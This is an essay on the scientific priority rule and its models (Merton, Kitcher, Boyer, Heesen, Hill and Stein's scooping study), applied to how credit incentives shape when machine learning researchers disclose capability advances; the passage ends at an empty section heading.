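# Scientific priority credit and the disclosure of capabilities in machine learning

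## Scientific priority and how machine learning assigns it

In science, priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery. Under what sociologists call the priority rule, scientists give all or most of the credit for a finding to whoever makes it public first, and that credit tends to lead to jobs, grants and prizes. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, follow the same custom and assign credit quickly. They usually announce results in preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, most often on the website arXiv. Some results are capability advances, meaning that a system does something no system could do before. Capability disclosure means making such an advance public, in any amount of detail from the bare fact to a working copy of the system.

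Early disclosure lets other scientists check a result and build on it. It also leaves less time to consider possible harm before rivals and people with bad intentions learn of the advance. If researchers disclose early to get credit, then a reward that scientists designed for other purposes helps determine how fast capabilities spread.

### The priority rule

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard account of scientific priority in a 1957 paper, "Priorities in Scientific Discovery". Merton argued that science, as an institution for extending knowledge, values originality and rewards it mainly with recognition. He compared a discovery to personal property, and two biologists, Vale and Hyman, develop the comparison in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*. A secret finding belongs to the scientist alone, but it brings no reputation and doesn't help anyone else's work. To benefit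 from it, the scientist has to share it, give up control over who uses it, and trust colleagues to acknowledge its source. Rewarding priority therefore gives a scientist with an unpublished finding a selfish reason to publish it before anyone else does.

The quarrels looked to Merton like indignation at a broken rule rather than vanity, because shy and modest people fought over priority too, and friends or bystanders with nothing to gain often fought hardest. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that scientists learn to value humility as well as originality, so they want credit but dislike being seen to want it. Sigmund Freud's biographer wrote that Freud was never interested in priority, but Merton and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which he showed such an interest. Researchers today may be similarly reticent when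 asked whether credit motivates them.

The race between the physiologists Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally illustrates the rule. In October 1955, according to Asimov Press' *The Nobel Duel*, Schally published evidence that a substance from the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, makes the pituitary gland release one of its hormones. Guillemin's paper came out in the next issue of the same journal. Each regarded the substance as his own discovery and now knew he had a rival. They then competed over another hypothalamic hormone, TRF, which acts on the thyroid through the pituitary. Both groups published on its chemical structure in 1969, and the two men shared in a Nobel Prize in 1977.

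A race of this kind can slow disclosure as well as hasten it. Merton argued that the reward for being first leads scientists to hide their early work so that nobody can forestall them, and then to publish prematurely to establish a claim, which machine learning researchers call flag-planting. He quotes followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon, who complained in 1828–29 that the man of science worked in haste and isolation for fear that someone else would "get there first". A researcher who wants credit may thus say nothing for a year and then publish a month too soon, and a study that looks only at the last month will miss the earlier delay.

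### Multiple discovery, and who counts as first

Scientists who race for priority believe they have rivals, and Merton held that they are usually right, because multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same finding, is the normal course of science. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 cases in 1922. Merton went much further in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, claiming that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had one author. According to the historian Brooke, one of Merton's arguments was that scientists worry so much about priority because most single discoveries would have been multiples if somebody had not published first. But this worry shows only that scientists expect competition, and they could be wrong about how much of it there is.

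The available counts suggest that discoveries are often made independently by more than one researcher. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of famous coincidences shows only that they happen, since it leaves out all the discoveries made only once. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics gives a better idea of the rate. Of those who answered, 63% had been scooped at least once, meaning that someone else had published the same or a very similar result first. Only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, the risk for a whole project is about 2.5%. At that risk, a scientist who runs forty projects has roughly a 64% chance of being scooped at least once, which is consistent with the 63% in the survey. Clancy reports a rate of 2.9% for structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein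 model in a shared database. For US patents, the rate of formal disputes over who invented first is about 0.02%.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance of someone else publishing it stays at 2–3% a year, the probability that nobody has published it after twenty years is still between 54% and 67% (0.97 and 0.98, each raised to the twentieth power). This estimate treats all ideas alike, but Clancy stresses that independent discovery is a good deal more common for ideas that people can already tell will be important. Many capability advances probably belong in that group, since many teams pursue the same goals with the same published methods, though none of these rates comes from machine learning.

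The rate of simultaneous discovery matters because it determines how long a team can delay a result by withholding it. If five teams are a month away from the same result, a team that withholds it delays its publication by a month and gives up the credit. If no other team is close, withholding the result could delay it by years, and no competitor is about to claim the credit. Researchers usually cannot tell which situation they are in, and fear of being scooped pushes them toward assuming that other teams are close.

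Merton also argued that duplicated work can be useful. A second, independent finding helps confirm the first and makes other scientists more likely to notice the result; many published discoveries went unread until someone made them again. Having several teams work on a hard problem also makes it more likely that one of them will solve it. A strict priority rule gives the scientist who comes second little or no credit for these benefits.

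Deciding who came second can take more than comparing dates. Gross (1998), in *Do Disputes over Priority Tell Us Anything about Science?*, uses the TRF dispute to argue that discovery is "a retrospective social judgment" with no objective moment. Scientists reach that judgment, on this account, by reading papers according to shared working rules about what a discovery must contain. Schally's group reported isolating the hormone TRF from pig tissue in 1966. Guillemin's group reported synthetic compounds with TRF activity in April 1969. That same year, Schally and colleagues matched the hormone to a particular small molecule, and on 12 November Guillemin's group published the same structure for the sheep hormone, based on mass spectrometry. A reasonable person could call any of these the discovery. The philosopher Crease, in *Priority battles*, found the same problem in the quarrel over dark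 energy, where scientists who agreed that they had discovered it still disagreed about when.

Gross's objection does not make priority arbitrary, since someone who publishes ten years late is not first under any interpretation. Convention decides the close cases, and races produce close cases. Scientists also know their field's conventions in advance and aim to meet them. People will hurry to post preprints if their colleagues assign credit by preprint date, but they would hurry to get their work replicated if their field waited for an independent replication before awarding credit.

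### How machine learning assigns credit

Vale and Hyman divide making a priority claim into two steps, disclosure and validation. Disclosure happens at a moment that can be dated. Validation, in which other scientists decide whether the work is right and whether it matters, can take years. In 2016, when Vale and Hyman wrote, biologists did both through journals, which took from a few weeks to more than two years to publish a submitted paper. Machine learning researchers had already separated the two steps by posting papers on arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991. An arXiv paper carries a public date, and nobody has to approve its conclusions before it appears. In practice, that date is the usual evidence of who had an idea when.

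Validation comes from several sources. Acceptance at one of the main conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, serves the role that journal publication does in other fields, and it counts heavily when a student looks for a job. Citations accumulate more slowly and show whether others found the work useful. Much of the field measures progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Beating the best published result, called the state of the art, also earns a researcher credit, and people outside the field can quickly understand the claim. Public attention from social media and the press usually arrives within days, and may come before any reviewer has read the paper.

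These forms of credit require different levels of openness. Researchers can claim a record score by disclosing little more than the score. A conference paper has to describe the method, and citations come more easily to researchers who release code or a trained model that others can build on. The desire for credit can therefore lead researchers to publish a quick announcement with little detail or a slower, much fuller one, depending on the kind of credit they want.

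The conferences use double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities, to keep a famous name or university from swaying the decision. A signed preprint weakens this protection, because a reviewer who searches for the title will find the authors, but the large conferences have generally let authors post anyway. NeurIPS typically takes submissions in May and announces decisions in September. Rejected authors can try ICLR, which announces decisions around January, so a sound paper that needed two attempts may have been on arXiv for eight months before a conference accepts it. Authors who wait for acceptance before posting risk a rival posting the same result first.

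Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most prominent researchers, described the resulting mood in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, a blog post from about the start of 2020. Bengio wrote that students had become more protective of their ideas and were also in a hurry to put them out, for fear that someone elsewhere was working on the same thing. The same students thus showed both of the habits that Merton described. Conference deadlines came round about every two months, and students sometimes asked Bengio for an idea that they could finish for a deadline two months away. Bengio estimated that the output of a typical PhD was at least 50% higher than it had been twenty or thirty years earlier, and thought that depth and rigour had suffered.

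Bengio, who is well placed to see them, describes two separate pressures. One is the fear of being scooped, which is about priority. The other is the wish for as many accepted papers as possible, which is about the length of a CV and would persist even if no two teams worked on the same problem. Bengio's account is also in tension with the advice of Vale and Hyman, who tell biologists that rushing out small, incomplete pieces of work is a poor way to win recognition. They point out that people associate natural selection with Darwin more than Wallace because of the evidence in *On the Origin of Species*. Their advice may hold over a lifetime, but a student who will be looking for a job next year has less reason to rely on it.

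### Levels of capability disclosure

Suppose a team has trained a model that can find and exploit a certain kind of software flaw without human help. The team can disclose this in steps, each useful to different people.

The least a team can disclose about a capability is that it is possible. Rivals learn that the line of research can work, which may be the most expensive thing to find out for themselves. Would-be attackers learn what to look for but get nothing they can use. The public and regulators get a warning, and the owners of vulnerable software can start to prepare, though all of them have to take the team's word for it.

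When a team adds a benchmark score to its claim that a model can do a task, the team also discloses how well the model performs. Rivals can then try to beat the score, and a regulator can compare it with those of earlier models or with a legal threshold. The score is of little use to an attacker, and outsiders still cannot check it unless the team lets them test the model.

Publishing the method affects rivals most, since a competent group with enough computing power can then try to reproduce the result. A well-funded attacker can try too, independent scientists can look for mistakes, and regulators can begin to judge how hard it would be for others to obtain the capability. Releasing the code saves everyone the work of turning the description into a program, including people who could not have done it themselves.

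Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. An attacker with the weights doesn't need the skill or money to train a model, and can alter this one to remove its safeguards. Academics and government testers can examine it without the developer's permission. Nobody can reliably recall the weights once others have copied them, whereas a team that has published only a score can still withhold the rest.

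Good scientific practice favors the fuller disclosures in this range. Vale and Hyman say that a disclosure that deserves priority should include all the data, a written interpretation, and methods complete enough for others to replicate the work, and that it should appear in a permanent venue with a date stamp. Announcing only a score would not qualify. This standard protects science against empty claims. In the software example, it would also make full credit depend on disclosing the method.

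### The case for and against early disclosure

Much of the argument for disclosing results quickly is the ordinary argument for open science. Colleagues find errors sooner and stop working on problems that someone has already solved, and people outside the richest laboratories can use the result. People also cannot prepare for a capability they have not heard of. If several teams are about to make the same advance, one team's silence protects nobody for long and may leave the public as the last to know.

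Rushing to publish leads to more mistakes, and a false claim about a capability can mislead both rivals and regulators. A more serious concern is that flawed software takes time to repair, so an attacker who reads the paper on the day it appears has a head start on defenders who need months to respond. Publication also brings the next advance closer by showing competitors which research directions to pursue. The weight of these concerns against the benefits depends largely on how much is disclosed. Most of a warning's value comes from reporting that the capability exists and how well the system scored, while most of what an attacker needs is in the method, code and weights. A researcher could in principle publish the warning early and the rest later, if the field were willing to give credit for doing so.

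None of this shows that credit determines the timing of disclosure. A researcher might post a preprint the day it is finished because they believe in openness, because a grant is ending, or because an employer wants customers and investors to see it. The narrower question is whether the wish for credit changes when and how much a researcher discloses, compared with what the same person would otherwise do. Neither a fast preprint nor a researcher's statement that competition is fierce is enough to settle it. Better evidence would show the same kind of researcher behaving differently as the reward for being first rises or falls, or when a rival appears. It would also have to cover the early secrecy that Merton described, during which there is no preprint whose date can be checked.

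## Models of the race to publish

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of scientists who want credit and worked out what such scientists would do as the reward for being first rises or falls. These models can be used to find the conditions under which wanting credit speeds up or delays disclosure, but they cannot be used to measure how much any real researcher wants credit.

### Why reward only the first

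Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, based their defense of the priority rule on the difficulty of observing scientists' effort well enough to pay for it. A funder can't tell whether a chemist who found nothing in three years worked hard on a difficult question or hardly worked at all. The funder can see results, so payment has to depend on them. But once a finding is public, anyone can copy it and claim to have found it independently. Paying only the person who published first makes such claims pointless and avoids paying again for a discovery that society already has. Scientists therefore risk earning nothing from their research if someone else publishes first, though a regular salary for teaching partly offsets that risk.

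Credit for priority also encourages disclosure, and Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe priority as "an incentive scheme for disclosure". *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David, 1985) contrasts science with technology, where people want the private income that a discovery can bring. Models of priority races are about credit, but a company that announces a result to win customers has a different payoff, even if its researchers are racing for credit.

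Another defense of the rule is that it encourages scientists to try different methods. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which they all think is more likely to work, or they can guess and build models. If they all choose crystallography for that reason and it fails, nobody finds the structure. Chemists who want to win a prize will split between the two methods, because each one's chance of winning is the chance that the method works divided by the number of people using it. A method therefore becomes less attractive as more people use it, even if it is the better one.

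In one of Kitcher's formulas, n chemists using method i succeed with probability pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)). Suppose there are 100 chemists, with p₁ = 0.5 for X-rays, p₂ = 0.3 for model-building, and k = 0.1. A planner would assign about 53 to X-rays and 47 to models, giving the community a 0.795 probability of finding the structure. Chemists seeking the prize for themselves would settle at 63 and 37, which does almost as well, at 0.792. If all 100 used X-rays, the probability would be only 0.50. Kitcher also found cases where prize-seekers do not come close to the planner's result. A method may need a critical mass of people before it yields anything, so a chemist who switches alone gains nothing. A laboratory head can solve this problem by moving a whole group at once.

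Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, extended the argument by treating the rule as a way to distribute resources among research programs. In his account, the rule works best when society gets nearly all the benefit from the first success. That premise is hard to reconcile with Merton's point that a second, independent finding helps confirm the first.

The models also assume that scientists know a lot. Kitcher's prize-seekers know how likely each method is to work and how many colleagues have chosen it. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg argued that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes the behavior of both Kitcher's and Strevens's models, so that they no longer support the claim that the priority rule divides labor optimally. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*,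 Rubin and Schneider (2020) dispute that the rule is a fair reward scheme, since the way news of a discovery spreads can put some scientists at a disadvantage.

Even if the argument about dividing labor succeeds, it only supports rewarding whoever finds something first, and a chemist could find the structure first without publishing it first. The case for tying the reward to publication rests on Dasgupta and David's argument, which gives little guidance on how finished the work should be when published.

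### How long to hold a paper

Suppose a researcher already has enough for a paper but could improve it with more experiments. A paper held for t months is worth V(t) = 100(1 − 0.5e^(−t/3)) points of credit. Its value starts at 50 and approaches 100, with the gap halving about every two months. A rival publishes the same result at a rate of λ per month, so λ = 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance in any month. If the rival publishes first, the researcher's paper keeps a share s of its value, with s = 0 under the strict priority rule.

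The chance that the rival has not yet published after t months is e^(−λt), so expected credit is

V(t)[e^(−λt) + s(1 − e^(−λt))].

With s = 0 this is V(t)e^(−λt). Its slope is e^(−λt)[V′(t) − λV(t)], where V′(t) is the rate at which the paper improves, and the slope is zero when

V′(t)/V(t) = λ.

The researcher should therefore hold the paper as long as its monthly percentage growth in value exceeds the monthly risk of a scoop. For this V, the best wait is t = 3 ln[(1 + 3λ)/(6λ)], and the published paper is worth 100/(1 + 3λ). If λ is one third or more, the researcher should publish at once.

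When s is above zero, the right-hand side of the condition becomes λ(1 − s)e^(−λt)/[s + (1 − s)e^(−λt)]. It shrinks over time because, after a long wait, the rival has probably already published, so there is little left to lose by waiting longer. The results for four cases follow.

| Rival's rate per month (λ) | Share kept after a scoop (s) | Best wait in months | Value of the paper when published | Chance that the rival came first | Expected credit |
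|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 6.5 | 94 | 12% | 83 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 63 | 16% | 53 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 11.8 | 99 | 21% | 95 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 98 | 85% | 81 |

A rate of 0.2 could mean one very active rival or ten rivals at 0.02 each, since rates add. Going from one slow rival to ten cuts the best wait from more than six months to under one, and the paper loses a third of its value. Generous credit for second place leaves little reason to hurry. The best wait is then about 9.5 months, though any wait between six months and a year gives about 80 or 81 points. Publishing after 0.9 months, the best wait under the strict rule, would give only about 60.

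Researchers act on what they believe λ and s to be. Ryan Hill, who has studied scooping in structural biology with Carolyn Stein, told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences of being scooped are catastrophic when they probably are not. Researchers who overestimate the penalty will hurry as if s were near zero.

A result's importance affects the wait only indirectly, by attracting rivals. If every paper were worth ten times as much but faced the same competition, V′/V would be unchanged and so would the best date to publish. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, scientists choose both whether to take on a project and how long to spend on it. The most promising projects draw the most entrants, so scientists rush them most and do them worst. If the same holds for machine learning, researchers will hurry most over obviously important capability advances.

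### When rivals react

The rival's rate is fixed in the worked model, but a real rival is making a similar calculation. Suppose two researchers have the same unfinished paper, both know this, and whoever publishes second gets nothing. If one plans to publish in six months, the other does better by publishing a day earlier, and the first then does better by publishing a day before that. This continues until both publish immediately, when their papers are worth 50 instead of the nearly 100 they could have been worth later.

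If the runner-up can instead take as long as they like to finish the paper and still keep 80% of its value, second place is worth up to 80, so neither researcher wants to be first with a paper worth less than that. A paper reaches 80 after about 2.7 months, and the researchers stop undercutting each other at that point. Credit for second place still helps, but far less than the 9.5 months in the table suggest.

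Researchers rarely know whether a rival has already had the same idea. In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) modeled a race with this uncertainty, in which each researcher decides how long to let an idea mature before publishing. They proved that when the two researchers are similar, the race has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither researcher would gain by changing only their own, and that a differential equation describes it.

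The worked model helps explain why private breakthroughs stop the undercutting. If the rival has a constant chance λ each month of having the idea, and then holds it for a fixed time, the rival's paper still appears at a rate of λ once that time has passed. The length of the delay therefore doesn't affect the condition for each researcher, which is again V′/V = λ. Both wait 6.5 months when λ is 0.02 and 0.9 months when it is 0.2, even though each is responding to the other. The differential equation is needed when the rate of breakthroughs changes over time.

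Bobtcheff and colleagues also found that improving researchers' ability to discover ideas and improving their ability to develop them have contrasting effects on quality. The formula for the published paper's value, 100/(1 + 3λ), suggests a reason. Faster discovery by everyone raises λ, which lowers the value, while faster development reduces the 3, which raises it. If papers matured twice as fast, the published paper would be worth 77 instead of 63 at λ = 0.2. A tool that helps everyone find results could thus make a field's work hastier, while one that helps everyone check and finish results could make the published work better. In the working-paper version, Bobtcheff and colleagues add that when researchers differ in ability, the faster discoverers also let their ideas mature longer. This makes sense because a fast researcher's rivals are on average slower.

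The rule can have such effects even if nobody calculates anything. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulated a population of scientists who each have a habitual sample size. Larger samples are more likely to detect a real effect but take longer to collect, which gives competitors time to publish first. Successful scientists have more imitators in the next generation, so habits that help scientists publish first spread even if nobody knows why they work. In the simulation, rewarding priority made samples shrink over the generations, and the average study became less informative.

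A fixed set-up time for every study, whatever its size, reduces the advantage of running small studies. For example, an effect might be so weak that a study with 100 subjects per group detects it 11% of the time and a study with 300 per group detects it 23% of the time. Without set-up time, a hasty scientist can run three small studies in the time a careful one runs a single large study, and has a 29.5% chance of at least one positive result (1 − 0.89³). If setting up each study takes as long as collecting 300 subjects per group, two small studies take 800 units of time (one unit being the time to collect one subject per group) and give a 21% chance, while the large study takes 600 and gives 23%, so the careful scientist has the advantage.

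Tiokhin and colleagues found that increasing the reward for second place also reduced the harm done by competition. Increasing the reward for negative results had the opposite effect, as the essay *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* explains. Because a publication earned the same reward however weak the study was, scientists could benefit from running many small studies that found nothing.

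The essay also quotes a reviewer who thought the major results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The criticism is fair of the main finding, since a simulation in which care takes time and only the first to finish gets credit is bound to favor haste. The results on start-up costs and negative findings are less obvious. If start-up costs work in machine learning as they do in the simulation, a student who can run a new experiment overnight will be more tempted to rush than a team that must finish a months-long training run before testing anything.

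### Why the same rule can cause secrecy

The models so far treat each paper as the end of its race, but many results are steps toward a bigger one, and publishing a step gives it to every rival pursuing the bigger result. By the summer of 1958, the physicists Schawlow and Townes had worked out the principle of the laser but had not built one. They published the idea and applied for a patent, which they won on priority over a rival, Gould, who applied for a similar one the following March. Publishing the idea also set off a race among American laboratories to build a laser from it, and Maiman built the first working one in May 1960.

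Boyer (2014), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, models the choice between publishing intermediate results and keeping them secret. Two scientists work through a chain of steps, each with the same probability p of completing a step in any period. Publishing a step earns credit but lets the rival catch up. If all the steps are equally hard and equally rewarded, a scientist who publishes each one immediately does better than one who saves everything for the end. In a chain of two steps, secrecy is better only if the second step earns more than (2 − p)/(1 − p) times as much credit as the first (about twice as much when research is hard and p is small), or if the second step is more than about twice as easy as the first.

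An example in *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016) helps explain these thresholds. Two equally able researchers face a first step with reward R₁ and a second step with reward R₂, which takes twice as long on average. One of them has just solved the first step. If she publishes, she collects R₁ and has an even chance at the second step, for an expected total of R₁ + R₂/2. If she keeps quiet, she can start on the second step while her rival is still on the first. The rival's step takes half as long on average, so she has a one-in-three chance of finishing first and collecting both rewards. Otherwise the rival publishes the first step and they race evenly for the second. Her expected credit from secrecy is (R₁ + R₂)/3 + (2/3)(R₂/2), or R₁/3 + 2R₂/3. Secrecy therefore earns her more than publishing if R₂ is more than four times R₁.

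Banerjee and colleagues then proved a general condition for chains of any length. Immediate sharing is an equilibrium if each step earns at least α times as much credit per month of expected work as any later step, where α is the most able researcher's share of the total ability in the race. With two equal researchers, α is one half. This agrees with Boyer's factor of two and with the factor of four in the example, where the second step also takes twice as long.

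The condition is easier to meet with many equal researchers than with one dominant team. With ten equal researchers, α is 0.1, so researchers still share even if the last step earns ten times as much credit per month as the first. If one team has 80% of the ability in the field, the condition can fail once a later step earns more than 1.25 times as much. A team far ahead of its rivals has the most to gain from withholding a step because it can probably finish the next one before anyone catches up, whereas among many equal researchers a rival is likely to publish the step soon anyway.

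Secrecy can slow the field's progress. If a project has thirty steps, each of which would take one researcher a month on average, ten researchers who share every step finish in about three months. If all ten work in secret, each has to solve all thirty steps alone, and even the fastest will typically need more than twenty months. Banerjee and colleagues show that the delay caused by secrecy can grow in proportion to the number of researchers.

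Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, studied essentially the same game to explain why scientists share. "Communism" is Merton's name for the norm that findings belong to everyone. Strevens had argued that scientists would all be better off if everyone shared, but that each has a selfish reason not to, so they need something like a social contract. Heesen replied that credit for intermediate results can be enough. If each step earns at least as much credit relative to its difficulty as later steps do, then immediate sharing is the only equilibrium, and a scientist who deviates from it expects less credit. Scientists who just try a different policy now and then, and keep it if it earns them more credit, also learn to share.

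Credit is not always proportional to difficulty, and another of Heesen's examples shows that scientists may then hide their results. Two equally fast scientists can earn 16 points for each of two steps, but the second step takes a third as long as the first. If both share or both hide the result of the first step, each expects 16 points. If only one hides it, that scientist expects 17 and the other 15. Hiding is better whatever the other does, so both hide. Heesen acknowledges that real credit often follows the social value of a contribution rather than its difficulty, and that whoever completes the last step may get an outsized share. The theorem also covers only work that is large enough to publish. Strevens objected that this leaves raw data and details of method hidden, and Heesen answered that scientists do share such things much less.

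The results of an older survey, reported in American Scientist's *Sharing in Science*, are similarly mixed. In it, 68% of the scientists said they were very willing to share with other academics, but 51% agreed at least somewhat that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority. About 30% had withheld results before publication at least once in the previous three years. Of those who had, 67% called protecting their own ability to publish very important, and 75% said the same of their students' ability. These are the reasons one would expect from the models, though the survey can't show whether the scientists who withheld results were those facing a large final reward.

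Employers face a related choice with different payoffs. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* models a leader in a research and development race who may reveal progress to persuade a rival to give up. When competition in the product market is weak, the leader reveals results that are promising enough but may keep very good ones secret, and becomes more secretive the more disclosure helps the rival. A company may therefore announce partial progress to discourage competitors rather than because its researchers want credit.

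The sharing models imply that when researchers disclose capability advances depends on how their field divides credit. If each small gain on a benchmark counts as a publishable record, researchers have a reason to disclose each one immediately. With a famous open problem, most of the fame goes to whoever finishes it, so they have a reason to keep partial progress secret until they solve it and then publish as fast as they can.

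### The cost to other people

The models of Boyer and of Banerjee and colleagues measure society's interest by how fast research progresses, so they treat secrecy as a failure. Tiokhin and colleagues focus on unreliable findings. No model in this literature reduces the researcher's reward when a correct and useful result harms people outside the race. For a capability that attackers could exploit, such as finding flaws in software, that harm may outweigh the credit.

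It is easy to add to the timing model. Suppose the researcher has privately warned the people at risk, who are repairing their systems. If the capability becomes public t months after the discovery, it causes harm of D(t) = 60e^(−t/6), in the same units as credit. The harm is 60 if publication is immediate and about 22 after six months, and it is the same whether the researcher or the rival publishes first. A further delay by the researcher reduces the harm only if the rival has not yet published, which has probability e^(−λt). So under the strict priority rule, the slope of expected credit minus expected harm is e^(−λt)[V′(t) − λV(t) − D′(t)], and the best time to publish satisfies

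V′(t) − D′(t) = λV(t).

Since the harm is falling, −D′(t) is positive and represents the damage that another month of waiting would prevent. A researcher who doesn't bear the harm leaves this term out and publishes when V′(t) = λV(t). This is too early, because waiting longer would still bring a net benefit. The numbers 60 and 6 affect only how much too early.

With one slow rival (λ = 0.02), a researcher who bears the harm waits 11.1 months instead of 6.5, and expected harm falls from 22 to 13. In the crowded field (λ = 0.2), the wait rises from 0.9 months to 2.2, and expected harm falls from 53 to 45. Reducing expected harm below about 33 in the crowded field would require the rival to wait as well, because the rival is otherwise likely to publish while many systems are still exposed.

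In both cases the longer wait lowers the researcher's expected credit by only about 3.5 points, while it prevents about 9 points of harm in the quiet field and 7.5 in the crowded one. Expected credit hardly changes when publication moves slightly away from the date that is best for the researcher. A fairly small reward for waiting could therefore be enough to make researchers publish later, at least if they judge the risk of a scoop accurately.

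The result assumes that the harm shrinks with time. If nobody is repairing anything and the harm would be the same next year, D′(t) is zero and delaying publication does not reduce the harm. The only choice left is whether to publish at all, and a rival may publish anyway. If disclosure mainly helps other people by warning them, the missing term has the opposite sign, and a researcher who spends six months polishing a paper publishes too late.

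A researcher who announces a result but withholds the method may still cause the harm. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* quotes a history of the transistor which estimates that, by the end of 1947, perhaps twenty-five organizations could have made one just from knowing it was possible.

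## Experiments and natural experiments on scooping in other sciences

In the models, a reward for being first makes researchers publish sooner, after less work. This is difficult to test on real scientists because rivals can't be assigned at random, and a team that loses a race may drop the project and leave no record of it. Psychologists and economists have instead used a laboratory game that rewards players for being first, and an archive of protein structures that preserves the work of losing teams as well as winning ones.

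### A race in the laboratory

Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, had 260 students at Arizona State University play a computer game. Each player sees a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding either yellow or blue, and has to say which color is in the majority. Clicking a tile reveals its color, but players can click only once per second. A player who has seen six yellow tiles and one blue has about an 88% chance of being right with yellow. More clicks would improve those odds but take more time. Players earn 15 cents for a right answer and lose 15 cents for a wrong one.

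Some students played alone for twenty minutes. The others played through the same grids against the recorded performance of an earlier solo player. If that player had already answered a grid correctly, a later answer did not count. Students with a competitor revealed 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than students who played alone (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0), and their accuracy was 7 percentage points lower.

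A researcher with a rival could also respond by working harder. To allow for this, Tiokhin and Derex ran a second version in which players had to solve an arithmetic problem before each click, so that they could beat a competitor by working faster, without gathering less information. Players with a competitor solved the problems no faster, but they revealed 3.1 fewer tiles, and their accuracy again fell by 7 points. Earlier experiments had found that competition makes people work harder. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that their players guessed early because it was the easier way to win. The arithmetic may also have been too easy for anyone to speed up much.

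The game probably understates the effect of a rival, because solo players also had a reason to hurry. They had twenty minutes and got through more grids if they worked faster, while players with a competitor had a fixed set of grids and no time limit. The game also penalized wrong answers heavily, whereas a scientist whose finding later fails to replicate may lose little.

In other respects, the game leaves out ways of avoiding haste. Players couldn't move to a less crowded problem, and their competitors were recordings that couldn't react. The result is good evidence that rewarding only whoever is first can make people announce an answer too early, but because the reward was cash, it can't show how much scientists care about credit.

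### What coming second costs

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing crystals and exposing them to X-rays. Their field is useful for studying the effects of credit alone, because protein structures are rarely patentable and about 85% of the scientists work at universities. Journals require researchers to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the deposit hidden, even from editors and reviewers, until the paper appears or a year has passed.

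Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this hidden period to find races. If two teams each deposited the same or a very similar protein before the other's structure became public, both had finished the work without seeing the other's answer. The winner is the team whose structure the archive released first. They left out finishes less than two weeks apart and found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

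In one case, Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, raced to determine the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine did. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and the archive released the two structures in June and August. After five years, Irvine's paper in *Science* had 52 citations and Leiden's in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* had 39.

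Comparing winners with losers would be misleading if the better laboratories usually won. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from a top-50 university (28% versus 22%), but the teams' backgrounds and track records would predict only about 6% more citations for the winners. Adjusting for these differences hardly changes the results, so chance seems to have decided many of the races.

The losers did worse, but not nearly as badly as a strict priority rule implies. Their projects were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published than the winners' projects, 88% of which were published. They were 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and they received 21% fewer citations over five years. The losing paper received about 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

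The citation penalty depended heavily on the delay. Losers whose structures came out within about a month of the winner's had as many citations as the winner, while a delay of eight months was associated with about 50% fewer. Some of this difference may arise because discouraged or weaker teams take longer. Still, the timing model's assumption that a runner-up keeps the same share of credit however long the paper takes was too generous.

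Most of the citation penalty came from where the papers were published. When both papers in a race appeared in ranked journals, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Of the scooped papers that appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90% were already under review when the rival's structure came out. It seems that editors at these journals rarely accept a paper once someone else has published the result, and that readers mostly follow the editors' choices when deciding what to cite.

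Reputation mattered about as much as priority. In races between evenly matched teams, the winner received about 55% of the citations. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65%, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. Being first therefore raised a well-known laboratory's share from 54% to 65% and a little-known one's from 35% to 46%, a gain of 11 points for each.

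Scooped scientists were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures five years later. Citations to their later papers were 34% lower for newcomers and 16% lower for veterans, although neither group published significantly fewer papers. The effects over ten years are smaller and too imprecise to rely on. Students and other beginners thus stand to lose more from being scooped, which fits the hurry that Bengio described among machine learning students.

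These figures come from teams that had already finished when they were scooped. Hill and Stein also looked at teams scooped after collecting their data but before depositing a structure. Those that continued took about 1.4 years longer to publish than teams scooped later in the process. They added more structures to their papers, wrote more about what the protein does, and often used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Competition for priority may therefore speed up the first disclosure of a result but delay the second, since a scooped team has less reason to hurry.

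### What scientists expect it to cost

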